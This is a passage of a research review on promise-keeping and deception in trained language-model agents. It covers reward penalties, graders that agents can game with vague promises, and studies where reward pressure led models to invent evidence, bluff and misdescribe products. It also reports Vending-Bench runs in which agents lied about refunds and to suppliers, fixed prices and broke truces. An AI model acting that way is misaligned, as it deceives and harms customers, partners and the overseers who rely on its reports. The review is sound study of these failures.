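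Keeping a promise should be easier than the tasks in *Self-CTRL* in one respect, because an agent can usually reread its promise before it acts, while the model in those tasks wrote its description and its response each without seeing the other. But it is harder in a more important respect, because the ordinary reward in the trust game favors breaking the promise every time A goes in, and nothing in the *Self-CTRL* tasks rewarded the model for contradicting itself.

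### What the training records must contain

To apply a commitment penalty, the developer needs a record of each episode's promises and actions, any conditions or releases, and the gain from breaking the promise. Games supply most of this automatically. In one record from the shared lake, Shi and colleagues assigned GPT-5-nano an announcement that it would catch one fish, and it took five after the other two players had announced they would take none. The breach earned it 4 extra fish, so a penalty of 3 would not have deterred it. But the lake could sustain a total catch of nine, so nobody lost anything. The developer would have to decide whether to penalize such a breach or excuse it because the other players had no reason to mind.

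The records also need episodes in which breaking a promise earns more reward than keeping it, since an agent learns nothing about promises when keeping them earns the highest reward. If every B in the records announces "I will roll" and should then roll, the model may learn only to repeat a phrase. The records should therefore include episodes in which B has promised nothing, or in which someone other than B made the promise to A, so that the model can learn that the obligation depends on who promised what to whom.

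Shi and colleagues also recorded a private plan before each announcement. Penalizing the model when its announcement differs from its plan would add a lying cost, which targets insincere promises. But it would also encourage the model to write plans that match its announcements, whatever it later does, so the plans are more useful for checking the training than for scoring the model.

In ordinary conversation, a program must first find the promises. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built one that detects promises an agent has no means of keeping, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. A language model picks out the promises, and fixed rules compare them with the agent's tools. Without tools or information about their limits, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters made an empty promise or falsely reported an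 action as done in 45.9% of their responses, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%.

On 400 human labels, the checker's agreement with people on the outcome of a response was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to measure how often models fail but risky as a reward, because training would push the model toward responses that the checker wrongly passes. When a tool can fulfill a promise, the checker tests only whether the agent called a suitable tool, so a model could get full credit for promising a reminder at nine and scheduling it for midnight.

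Suitable conversations are also scarce. Tang and colleagues searched two large public collections of chat logs for requests that invite a promise of later action, but no candidate passed their review. People mostly ask chatbots for text rather than later action. Just over half of the 293 requests in the final set came from templates the researchers wrote by hand. They used the checker to test prompt changes and rewrite faulty replies, but did not train a model with it.

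### Learning from worked examples

The example route avoids rewards during training, but somebody has to work out the right answers beforehand. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, calculated them from a formula and used them to fine-tune GPT-4o. Their moral agent gives equal weight to its own expected payoff and to what it would earn if its partner followed the same strategy:

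$$U = 0.5\,E[\text{own payoff} \mid \text{partner plays as expected}] + 0.5\,E[\text{own payoff} \mid \text{partner plays like me}].$$

The second half is a version of Kant's test of whether one could want everyone to act the same way. A selfish agent, trained for comparison, had its own expected payoff as its only objective.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned each agent on 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice. The payoffs varied, but the assumed beliefs about the partner were always that 33% of first movers cooperate, and that 28% of second movers cooperate if the first mover cooperated and 11% if the first mover defected. Every example set out the calculation step by step before giving the answer. For 80% of the examples, they used only payoffs where the agent's best choice differed from that of other types, such as a pure altruist. They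 then tested the agents in 50 sessions on six versions of each of three games.

| | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second mover cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trusted player returns money in a trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |

The examples clearly changed the model, since the selfish agent stopped cooperating as second mover altogether. Describing the agent as selfish or moral in the prompt had left cooperation high either way. The examples did not make the moral agent more trustworthy, because the original GPT-4o already returned the money nearly every time, but they added some response to the payoffs.

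The training transferred imperfectly to the trust games. In one game, the trusted player could keep 90 and leave 10 for the other player, or give each player 50. An agent equally likely to play either role would average 50 whether everyone kept the money or everyone shared it. The moral half of the formula therefore gives both choices the same value, and the selfish half gives keeping a higher value, yet the moral agent shared every time. In another game, where keeping the money earned 80 instead of 90, the agent shared only 30% of the time, although the temptation was smaller.

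*MoralReason* (2025) criticized Tennant and colleagues, and an earlier version of the GPT-4o study, for studying particular games rather than moral reasoning in general. The 2026 version of the GPT-4o study partly answers this criticism. In a setting where two sellers repeatedly set prices, the moral agent charged more than the competitive price when the prompt hinted at collusion, but less than the selfish agent or the original model. When the prompt stressed competition, the moral agent charged less than the competitive price.

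None of this depends on what the agent has said. Suppose an agent with the moral formula plays the original trust game, is equally likely to be A or B, and goes in when it is A. It averages 10 if everyone rolls and 7 if nobody does, so the moral half of the formula favours rolling by 3. The selfish half favours not rolling by at most 2, because the agent gains 4 only when it is B, which is half the time. The agent therefore rolls whether or not it has promised to, and would do the same after a switch of partners.

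A developer could generate promise examples in the same way, from a formula with a fixed penalty κ for breaking one's word. The filter would have to keep cases where a promise-keeper would choose differently from both an altruist and a selfish player. Each example would also need a matching one with the same payoffs but no promise, where the correct answer is to take the money. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) took a similar precaution when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to respond to a new kind of threat. Its 69 training scenarios also included ordinary threats, to keep the model's response to them unchanged, and pointless threats, which the model was supposed to resist.

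### Rewards and examples on the same task

One experiment allows a comparison of the two routes, on honesty instead of promises. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to play a seller persuading a buyer to visit a house. They measured deception by how far the conversation moved the buyer's beliefs away from the truth:

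$$\text{misalignment} = \frac{\lVert f - b_{\text{end}}\rVert_1 - \lVert f - b_{\text{start}}\rVert_1}{n},$$

where $f$ lists the house's true features as ones and zeros, $b$ gives the buyer's beliefs about them, and $n$ is the number of messages from the seller. A language model estimated the beliefs. Of the five measures they tried, this one agreed best with 20 human raters, with a correlation of 0.79.

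| Training | Success at the task | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| PPO with misalignment in the reward | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Training with rewards cut deception by 77.6%, but task success fell by about a quarter. Abdulhai and colleagues did not consider this a major loss. Training on filtered examples halved deception with almost no loss of task success, so a developer under commercial pressure might well prefer it. The results come from one small model on one task, selling a house visit to a simulated buyer who did not suspect deception.

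The measure has a weakness as a reward because a seller can lower its score for a lie by adding small talk. Suppose the house has no garage, and the seller raises the buyer's belief that it has one from 0.5 to 0.9. The score is 0.2 if the seller wrote two messages and 0.1 if it wrote four. Dividing by a fixed number instead of the number of messages would prevent this.

For promises, the developer could replace the features of the house with what the agent later does. The seller can improve its score only by changing what it writes, because it can't change whether the house has a garage. An agent that makes a promise can also improve its score by keeping the promise.

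### Rewarding moral reasoning instead of moral action

An agent that negotiates with strangers reads text that they control, and some of them may try to persuade it to abandon its moral principles. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) tested whether moral training withstands such attempts. All the trained agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat. One group received only the game's payoffs as reward. A second group also received a reward based on the rule against betraying a cooperator, and a third received one for the quality of its moral reasoning, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

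Singh then gave the agents 30 short stories, each with four possible actions rated from 0 to 1 for harms such as deception and selfishness. The table shows how much worse the agents' choices became on average when the prompt also included a hostile persona, which told them to adopt an unscrupulous character or set ethics aside.

| Model | Untrained | Payoffs only | Reward for moral action | Reward for moral reasoning |
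|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 0.061 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.027 |

Training with either moral reward protected the largest model well, while training on payoffs alone gave almost no protection. The 9B results show the same pattern with more uncertainty, and the differences for Llama could be due to chance. However, personas based on named fictional characters made even the morally trained 27B agents choose clearly worse actions, and they had their full effect on the morally trained 9B agents.

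In a larger test with 205 stories, Singh trained the 27B model five times under each reward and included hostile personas in a quarter of the episodes. The average worsening was 0.175 for the untrained model, 0.045 with the action reward and 0.030 with the reasoning reward. It was 0.168 with random rewards, so practice with the personas alone did not protect the agents.

The success of the action reward is hard to explain. The 27B model cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before any training, and the moral part of the reward applied in only 10 of 3,040 attempts. In the rest, the model received the same reward as an agent trained on payoffs alone. Singh suggests that rare rewards in a consistent direction may be enough, but did not test an equally rare reward without moral content. A developer training promise-keeping could face the same difficulty with a model that already keeps nearly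 all its promises in the training games.

Training with either moral reward lowered the 27B model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about right and wrong from 78% to 66.5%. The reasoning reward also depends on a grader whose scores Singh did not check against human judgments. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the grader gave nearly every answer the same score, and Singh concluded that the model learned to sound ethical without acting any better.

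*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studies a related gap, in which a model judges an action wrong as an observer but takes it when placed in the situation. An agent rewarded for its reasoning could similarly write well about the importance of keeping one's word and still break its promise to roll. With promises, the developer doesn't have to rely on the reasoning, because the log records what the agent announced and what it did.

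## How reward pressure erodes promise-keeping in training

The log shows which promises an agent broke, but a penalty for breaking them has to outweigh whatever else the developer rewards. Training favours breaking a promise when

$$g > \kappa + s,$$

where $g$ is the gain from breaking it, κ is the internal penalty, and $s$ is the expected sanction, meaning the loss that others would impose multiplied by the chance that they would impose it. If nobody else enforces promises, $s$ is zero and the internal penalty has to be enough by itself.

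A fixed penalty of κ = 5 is enough in the trust game but fails when the stakes are ten times higher, whereas a guilt penalty grows with A's loss. A developer could make κ grow too, for instance by setting it at 1.25 times the gain from breaking the promise. That works in a game, where a program can calculate the gain, but a shop rarely knows exactly what its agent saved by ignoring a promise.

When training ranks attempts against one another, as in the bargaining experiment with Qwen3-8B, a penalty that is slightly too small can be as useless as no penalty. If every attempt starts after A has gone in, the attempts that break the promise still rank first with a penalty of 3.9 but rank last with a penalty of 4.1.

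The condition predicts which habits training reinforces. Once training stops, the penalty no longer applies, and the agent acts on the habits it has. If breaking a promise in training would have gained it between 1 and 10, its record there is weak evidence of what it will do when it could gain 10,000.

### What an agent can learn instead of honesty

A penalty for broken promises also makes other habits more attractive, including some that are no better for A. Take the earlier invented figures, in which A goes in 90% of the time after a clear promise and 40% of the time after silence. Suppose also that a vague note, such as "you won't regret it", brings A in 70% of the time, and that the grader treats it as a promise only one time in five. With κ at 5, B's average rewards are:

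| B's habit | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Clear promise, then roll | 9.5 |
| Clear promise, then don't roll, if the grader catches every breach | 8.6 |
| Clear promise, then don't roll, if the grader catches half | 10.9 |
| Vague promise, then don't roll | 10.6 |
| No promise, don't roll | 8.6 |

Honest promising earns B the most reward only if the grader catches nearly every breach and B doesn't learn to make vague promises. Raising κ above 8 makes up for a grader that misses half the breaches, and raising it to about 13 makes vague promises no longer worthwhile. But graders also flag promises that were kept. If this one wrongly flags a tenth of the promises B keeps, a κ of 13 lowers the reward for honest promising to 8.3, which is less than B earns by saying nothing and taking the money.

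If B can tell which interactions aren't graded, no κ is large enough to make it keep its promises in them. For example, if a developer scores an agent's chats but not its phone calls, the agent can learn to keep the promises it makes in chats and break the ones it makes by phone.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches that would appeal to simulated shoppers. One example shows how small a change can turn an omission into a falsehood. The untrained model's pitch for a Garmin watch case didn't mention what the case was made of. After one kind of training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after another it mentioned silicone, which appears nowhere in the product description. A penalty for provable falsehoods would deter the claim about silicone but not the one about high-quality materials.

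Silence is even harder to penalize. When the GPT-5.4 agents in the simulated settlement planned to deceive, they mostly withheld what they knew. Abdulhai and colleagues model a seller who can tell the truth about each feature of a house, lie about it or leave it out. Their penalty compares the buyer's beliefs with the truth instead of checking each statement, so it can catch a seller who misleads the buyer without saying anything false. But the penalty depends on another model's estimate of those beliefs.

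### A penalty that rises until breaches are rare

Instead of guessing κ, the developer can set a limit $d$ on how often the agent may break its promises and let the penalty adjust until the agent stays within it. The penalty, now written λ and called a multiplier, changes after each batch of training episodes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{breach rate} - d)\},$$

where η sets how fast it moves. Suppose the limit is 5%, η is 1, and B breaks every promise for as long as that pays. The multiplier rises by 0.95 per batch and passes 4 on the fifth, after which B keeps its promises. At ten times the stakes it passes 40 on the 43rd. The developer doesn't have to know the gain in advance, which is the main advantage over a fixed penalty.

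The multiplier then falls by 0.05 per batch until B again gets more reward from breaking promises than from keeping them. B breaks them, and the multiplier jumps back up. Over many batches B breaks about 5% of its promises, as the limit allows, but a developer who stops training while B is breaking promises gets an agent that breaks all of them. Real models change more gradually than B, so the swings are smaller but may not disappear.

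A limit on the average breach rate can also allow the worst breaches. Suppose an agent makes 90 promises with the trust game's usual payoffs and 10 with payoffs ten times larger, and the limit is 10%. Once λ reaches 5, the agent keeps the 90 small promises and breaks the 10 large ones. This puts it exactly at the limit, so λ stops rising. Its partners lose 1,000 on average from the 10 breaches, more than the 900 they would have lost if it had broken all the small promises instead. The developer could prevent this by setting a separate limit for each size of promise, or by weighting each breach by the partner's loss.

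A limit on breaches doesn't require the agent to promise anything either. In the earlier example where A goes in six times in ten without a promise, a silent B who takes the money averages 10.4. Once λ passes 3, B does better by staying silent than by making a promise and breaking it, so B stops promising. Its breach rate is then zero, and A is no better off. The limit also applies only to breaches that the grader catches. If the grader misses half of all breaches, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of 10%.

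### Rewarding an agent for its effect on listeners

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) described their aim as persuading as effectively as possible while staying above a set level of alignment, but they trained with a fixed penalty instead of that constraint. Their task used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A model playing the prosecutor had three turns to persuade another model, playing a juror, and was supposed to use only the evidence listed for the case. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting.

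The researchers first trained the models without a penalty, using GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Against a juror who started at 10%, the average rise grew from 49 to 86 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and from 37 to 86 for Qwen3-8B. The models invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six after 100 steps. They also made up more claims when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, although they hadn't been trained on either task.

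This setting rewarded lying. Across 8,800 dialogues, false information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change its belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger rise. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also among them, but the reward did not favour these over the dishonest ones.

Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned tactic in a dialogue. After 200 steps, the average number of such tactics had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. Coercion fell more than distortion did. The models also became much less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. The penalty counted each kind of tactic only once per dialogue, so after one fabrication a model could add five more without a further penalty. A penalty for broken promises should therefore count every breach.

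Their results also suggest that promise-keeping taught through worked examples may erode if the developer later trains for results. Fine-tuning the smaller model on clean dialogues written by GPT-5.4-mini initially cut its misaligned tactics by 45%, but the model soon returned to them once it was rewarded only for persuasion. Combining the examples with the penalty worked better than either alone, cutting the tactics by 72% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger one.

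Knowing what counts as dishonest did little to keep the models honest. Their reasoning sometimes showed that they knew a tactic was forbidden just before they used it. Wei and colleagues also trained models to recognize fabricated evidence. The models learned to do this almost perfectly but still used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

El and Zou rewarded models more directly for winning over an audience. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people chose between two messages at a time, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on the messages the majority preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict what the audience thought. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

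| Share of messages with false or misleading content | Untrained | Trained on preferred messages | Also trained on the audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

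Some of these increases are large only in relative terms. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% after the first kind of training, but that is only about five more pitches in a test of 1,024 products. The trained model also won only 50.08% of its contests, so the extra falsehoods can't have won it many customers. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The pattern across tasks still supports El and Zou's conclusion that training for popularity tends to increase falsehood, though most messages contained none.

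### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also adapt to competition without a change to its weights. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real skills, costs and timelines, and the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders told it. After one session, the agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions.

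When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the average win rate of the six models rose from 6% to 37% after this single revision. The share of turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 48% to 63%. But the models had been deceptive in 88% of sessions before the revision, and deceptive claims per session rose only from 3.3 to 3.7. That increase seems too small to explain a sixfold rise in the win rate, so the models probably also learned to write more persuasive bids or to choose their lies better.

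Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards honesty and others towards deception, and concluded that deception carries over better to new situations. In nine scenarios the agents hadn't seen, Qwen won the contract in all nine after reflecting on how to deceive and in about six after reflecting on how to be honest. Unrevised agents won one or two. Honest reflection therefore also carried over quite well, and a difference of about three contracts is weak evidence that deception carries over better.

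Agents steered towards honesty were sometimes deceptive too. Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session after honesty-guided reflection, compared with fewer than four after unguided reflection, although these claims appeared in fewer turns. The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which would mean that agents using a different strategy could not spread among deceivers. One round of revision can't show this, especially when the client can't check bids or remember past ones.

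### When honesty takes skill

Breaking a promise in the trust game pays more than keeping it however capable B is. Other promises are tempting to break because they are hard to keep. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a similar choice, between a claim that nobody can check and an honest answer that takes work. They asked a model whether a short program was correct. It earned $b$ for answering "correct", whether or not this was true. It earned $r$ for answering "buggy" only if it also gave an input on which the program failed. On a buggy program, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always pays. If the model's attempts to find a failing input succeed with probability $p$, honesty pays better when

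$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1.$$

One of the models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before training. If an honest success and a bluff each earned a reward of 1, an honest attempt would earn only 0.735 on average. For honest attempts to earn as much as bluffs, the reward for an honest success, $r$, has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff, $b$.

They tested the rule with GRPO on two code models, on school mathematics problems where the safe answer was "I don't know", and on logic puzzles. No run that started above the threshold ended with the model nearly always bluffing, but runs that started far enough below it usually did. In one set of puzzles, four runs started just below the threshold, at a ratio of 0.95, and fell to between 6% and 48% honest answers, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. They recovered because the success rate of the remaining honest attempts rose from 0.77 to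 about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1 before bluffing had eliminated those attempts.

Runs with a random reward did not recover this way. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest attempts in these runs at the same average rate, but regardless of whether the attempt was valid. All nine runs that started below the threshold collapsed into bluffing. A reward for keeping promises therefore needs to depend on a real check, because a grader that only matches the average rate gives the agent no reason to get better at delivering.

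Suppose a shop's agent has promised to trace lost parcels. It earns $b$ for telling the customer that it has finished searching, a claim nobody checks, and $r$ for a tracking record confirming the parcel's location. If it finds seven parcels in ten, $r$ has to exceed 1.43 times $b$, or training will favour false reports that the search is finished. As the agent gets better at tracing parcels, the developer can lower $r$. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this approach on their harder puzzles. A model trained first with a higher reward stayed at least 67% honest after they lowered it. A model trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and was at most 47% honest by the end.

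Rewarding honesty too heavily caused a different failure. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs that the two code models labeled correct fell from 80% and 74% before training to 45% and 52% after 100 steps. One model trained only on buggy programs did worse, labeling every correct program buggy by step 30. An agent that trains only on cases where it has made a binding promise could similarly learn to hand over money that it never promised.

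All these models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and most of the thresholds rest on one or two runs.

### When rewarding the company did not increase lying

The clearest evidence against agents becoming deceptive in general comes from customer service. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes conversations in which a company owes a customer something, such as a refund to their card, but the agent's instructions stress keeping the money. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the agent what the company owed, with no customer present. They counted lies only in conversations where the agent had answered correctly, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for lying.

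They then trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways, rewarding either the outcome the company preferred or the one it owed the customer. Before this training, the model lied in 51% of the test conversations.

| Training method | Rewarded for the company's outcome | Rewarded for the customer's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 52% | 40% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse conversations | 50% | 45% |
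| GRPO, 50 steps | 53% | 49% |

Only the fall to 40% was statistically clear (the 95% interval for the change was −18 to −3 percentage points). None of the three business-directed methods clearly raised lying, though the data are compatible with rises of up to about ten points.

The researchers also tried rewarding lies or their absence directly, as judged by GPT-5.1. Fine-tuning on conversations without lies lowered the rate by 2 points, from 47% to 45%, which could easily be chance. Selecting for honesty itself oddly did less than selecting for refunds, which is a reason to be cautious about the 11-point fall. Rewarding lies through paired conversations raised the rate by 8 points (interval −1 to +15), so a real increase is quite possible.

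Training can also change how often an agent's lies succeed. In conversations without the business incentive, 41% of the untrained model's lies succeeded, meaning the customer didn't catch them and usually lost out. After fine-tuning on conversations selected by the lie judge, 77% succeeded when the researchers had selected for lies and 76% when they had selected against them. Success rose by about the same amount in both cases, so this result doesn't demonstrate the claim in the survey *AI Deception* (2025) that efforts to remove deception favour more covert forms of it. The model may simply have become more convincing by training on so many of these conversations.

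### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in what they rewarded, how often lying paid and how long training ran.

| Study | What earned the reward | Did lying pay? | Length of training | Effect on deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | A juror more willing to convict | Yes, dishonest tactics went with larger rewards | 100 steps | Invented evidence rose from about 1 to over 6 items per trial |
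| El and Zou | A message that most of the audience preferred | Unclear, and not for every task | One pass through the training data | Mostly small increases |
| Ying and colleagues | Winning a contract | Probably, since the client couldn't check | One revision of the instructions | Deceptive turns rose from 48% to 63% |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | A confirmed honest answer or an unchecked claim | Always, on buggy programs | 30 to 200 steps | Depended on whether $pr/b$ was above 1 |
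| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* | Keeping what the company owed | Seldom | 50 steps for GRPO | No clear increase |

Lying usually failed in the customer-service experiment because customers could look up the policy. Under the business incentive, customers caught 68% of the untrained model's lies, and only 23% succeeded. The company got its preferred outcome in 10% of the model's conversations, while the customer got what the company owed in 49%. Fine-tuning towards the company's outcome therefore had far fewer successful examples to use than fine-tuning towards the customer's.

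Rare success also weakens GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts. The researchers used groups of four, and about a fifth of attempts earned the reward during training. If attempts succeed independently, 41% of such groups contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them. With the groups of 16 in the bargaining experiment, the figure would be about 3%. Fifty steps may also have been too few, since Wei and colleagues trained for 100 and rewarded even partial persuasion.

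These differences all predict the same result, so the studies can't show which matters most. The customer-service setting allows a fairly direct test because the researchers can change how trusting the customer is. Untrained Llama lied about equally often to wary and trusting customers, but its lies succeeded 16% of the time with wary customers and 40% with trusting ones. If the reward from lying drives the result, business-directed training with trusting customers should increase lying more than the same training with wary ones.

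None of these experiments let the listeners learn alongside the speaker. Listeners who do learn may stop believing the speaker, as Garrido-Merchán expects, and then the speaker gains nothing by lying. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) has a more hopeful result. It proves that informative messages emerge when both sides learn and the listener learns faster, although the standard model it uses concerns what a speaker knows, not what the speaker promises to do. Neither effect occurs when a company trains an agent against a fixed set of simulated customers, because those customers don't learn.

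### Evidence about facts, and the missing evidence about promises

Most of this evidence concerns lies about facts rather than broken promises. The prosecutors invented evidence, the sales models misdescribed products, and the code models gave false verdicts. The customer-service agents misstated policies. Refusing an owed refund resembles breaking a promise, but the agents hadn't made that promise themselves. Wei and colleagues included false promises among their 11 misaligned tactics, but invented evidence, misrepresentation and coercion account for most of the change they report.

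The bidding experiment comes closest to testing insincere promises, because a bidder that offers a delivery date it knows it can't meet is making one. But each session ended when the client chose a winner, and nobody had to deliver, so the experiment couldn't show whether competition also makes agents break promises they meant to keep.

Shi and colleagues' two studies of announcements measured broken promises, but they didn't train the models. *When Agents Lie* lists penalties for breaking announcements as future work. No one has yet directly measured how fast reward pressure weakens a habit of keeping promises, or how large a penalty would prevent this.

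The pressure could well be stronger for promises than for facts. A seller who lies about whether a house has a garage gains once, when the buyer believes it. In the trust game, B can be tempted twice, first to make a promise without meaning it and then to break it. But broken promises are easier to catch, since a program can compare an agent's words with its later actions without knowing anything else.

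A direct test could start with agents that already keep their promises in the trust game and train one group on payoffs alone, another on payoffs with a fixed penalty for breaking promises, and a third on payoffs with an adjustable penalty. The experimenter would vary the stakes and the share of broken promises that the grader catches. The results should include how many promises the agents make, how vague those promises are, and how much the agents' partners earn, because otherwise an agent that had learned to make no promises would have a perfect record.

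## Promises broken in pursuit of an assigned goal

An agent that kept its promises throughout training may still break them once deployed if its instructions set a goal that breaking them would serve. Its weights don't change, and all the pressure to break promises comes from the prompt. The most detailed evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending-machine business for a year. Andon Labs, a start-up, built it to test whether models could stay coherent over thousands of steps. It now also shows how they treat customers, suppliers and rivals.

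### The simulated business

In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500. It finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, stocks the vending machine, sets prices and answers complaints. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, and the score depends only on the final bank balance. The prompt, which Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes, tells the model to "do whatever it takes" to maximize that balance and gives no ethical guidance.

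In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AI models but saw them only under human names. They could report misconduct to management. The prompt has sometimes been harsher. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on the company's testing, quotes one for Claude Mythos Preview that threatened to shut down the less profitable agents.

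### A refund of $3.50

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026 with an average balance of $8,018. During one run, a customer called Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, and the model promised her $3.50. Radio Royal reports that the model then began to reconsider, reasoning that "every dollar matters". It weighed the $3.50 against the time more emails would take, and never sent the money.

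This looks like reneging, since the model seems to have changed its mind after making the promise. But in its year-end review, the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. Any promise of a refund that the model made after adopting that strategy was insincere.

The model also lied to suppliers. It had ordered from one supplier's competitors, but it told that supplier it bought exclusively from them and got 40% off. It then placed only one more order. The claim was a false statement of fact, but it came close to a promise because it gave the supplier reason to count on future business. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

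### The models that followed

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved much like Opus 4.6, and that this group's habits included lying about refunds. Andon Labs found no deception in the runs of Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors, and it earned far less than they did.

Claude Fable 5 followed in June. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

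In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

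In July, Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5 in the Arena against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs, while Sol won despite paying $655.

Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five runs without competitors, as TechFeed explains. TechRepublic and Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) both present that figure as its result in the Arena, where Sol actually finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200.

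Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of its behaviour. That result contrasts with Andon Labs' findings but doesn't contradict them. The card's list of evaluations doesn't include Vending-Bench, and the audit covers many kinds of situation, so a good score on it is a poor predictor of what a model will do in a year-long contest for profit.

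### Customers and cartels

The refund figures measure how much each model paid, not how many promises it broke. Opus 5 mostly ignored complaints, so it wronged customers without promising them anything. Bonnie's $3.50 is much clearer evidence of a broken promise than Opus 5's $8.54, though it is only one case.

The 11 broken truces were promises, but keeping them would have hurt the people buying the drinks, as Sol's conduct in the same round shows. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol suggested that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, when all three models were buying them at $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

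Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so one cent matters. Suppose that three sellers share 30 customers a day:

| | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit | Price customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone charges $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 | $2.15 |
| Sol charges $2.14 | $19.20 | $0 | $2.14 |

Sol gains $12.70 a day by breaking the pact, nearly all of it at its rivals' expense. The customers save 30 cents in total. They gain much more if the rivals cut their prices too, since the price can fall by up to 65 cents before anyone sells at a loss.

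Opus 4.8 did the opposite in one run. It agreed to a pact, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and later wrote approvingly that the collusion had "held perfectly". It also threatened to start a price war with agents that cut their prices. A simple count of broken promises would rank this run above Sol's, even though Opus 4.8's customers paid more.

Even if a price-fixing pact binds nobody, Sol deceived its rivals, because it almost certainly never meant to keep its price at $2.15. An agent that makes false promises to fellow price-fixers may well make them to honest partners too. The Arena can't test this unless the agents also have lawful deals to keep, such as an agreement to deliver stock that a rival has paid for.

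The count of 11 also doesn't adjust for how many truces an agent made. Opus 5 may have broken more than its rivals because it was less faithful or because it agreed to more truces. GPT-5.5 broke none in the five runs against Fable 5 because it never joined a cartel.

### Did honesty cost Opus 4.8 its profit?

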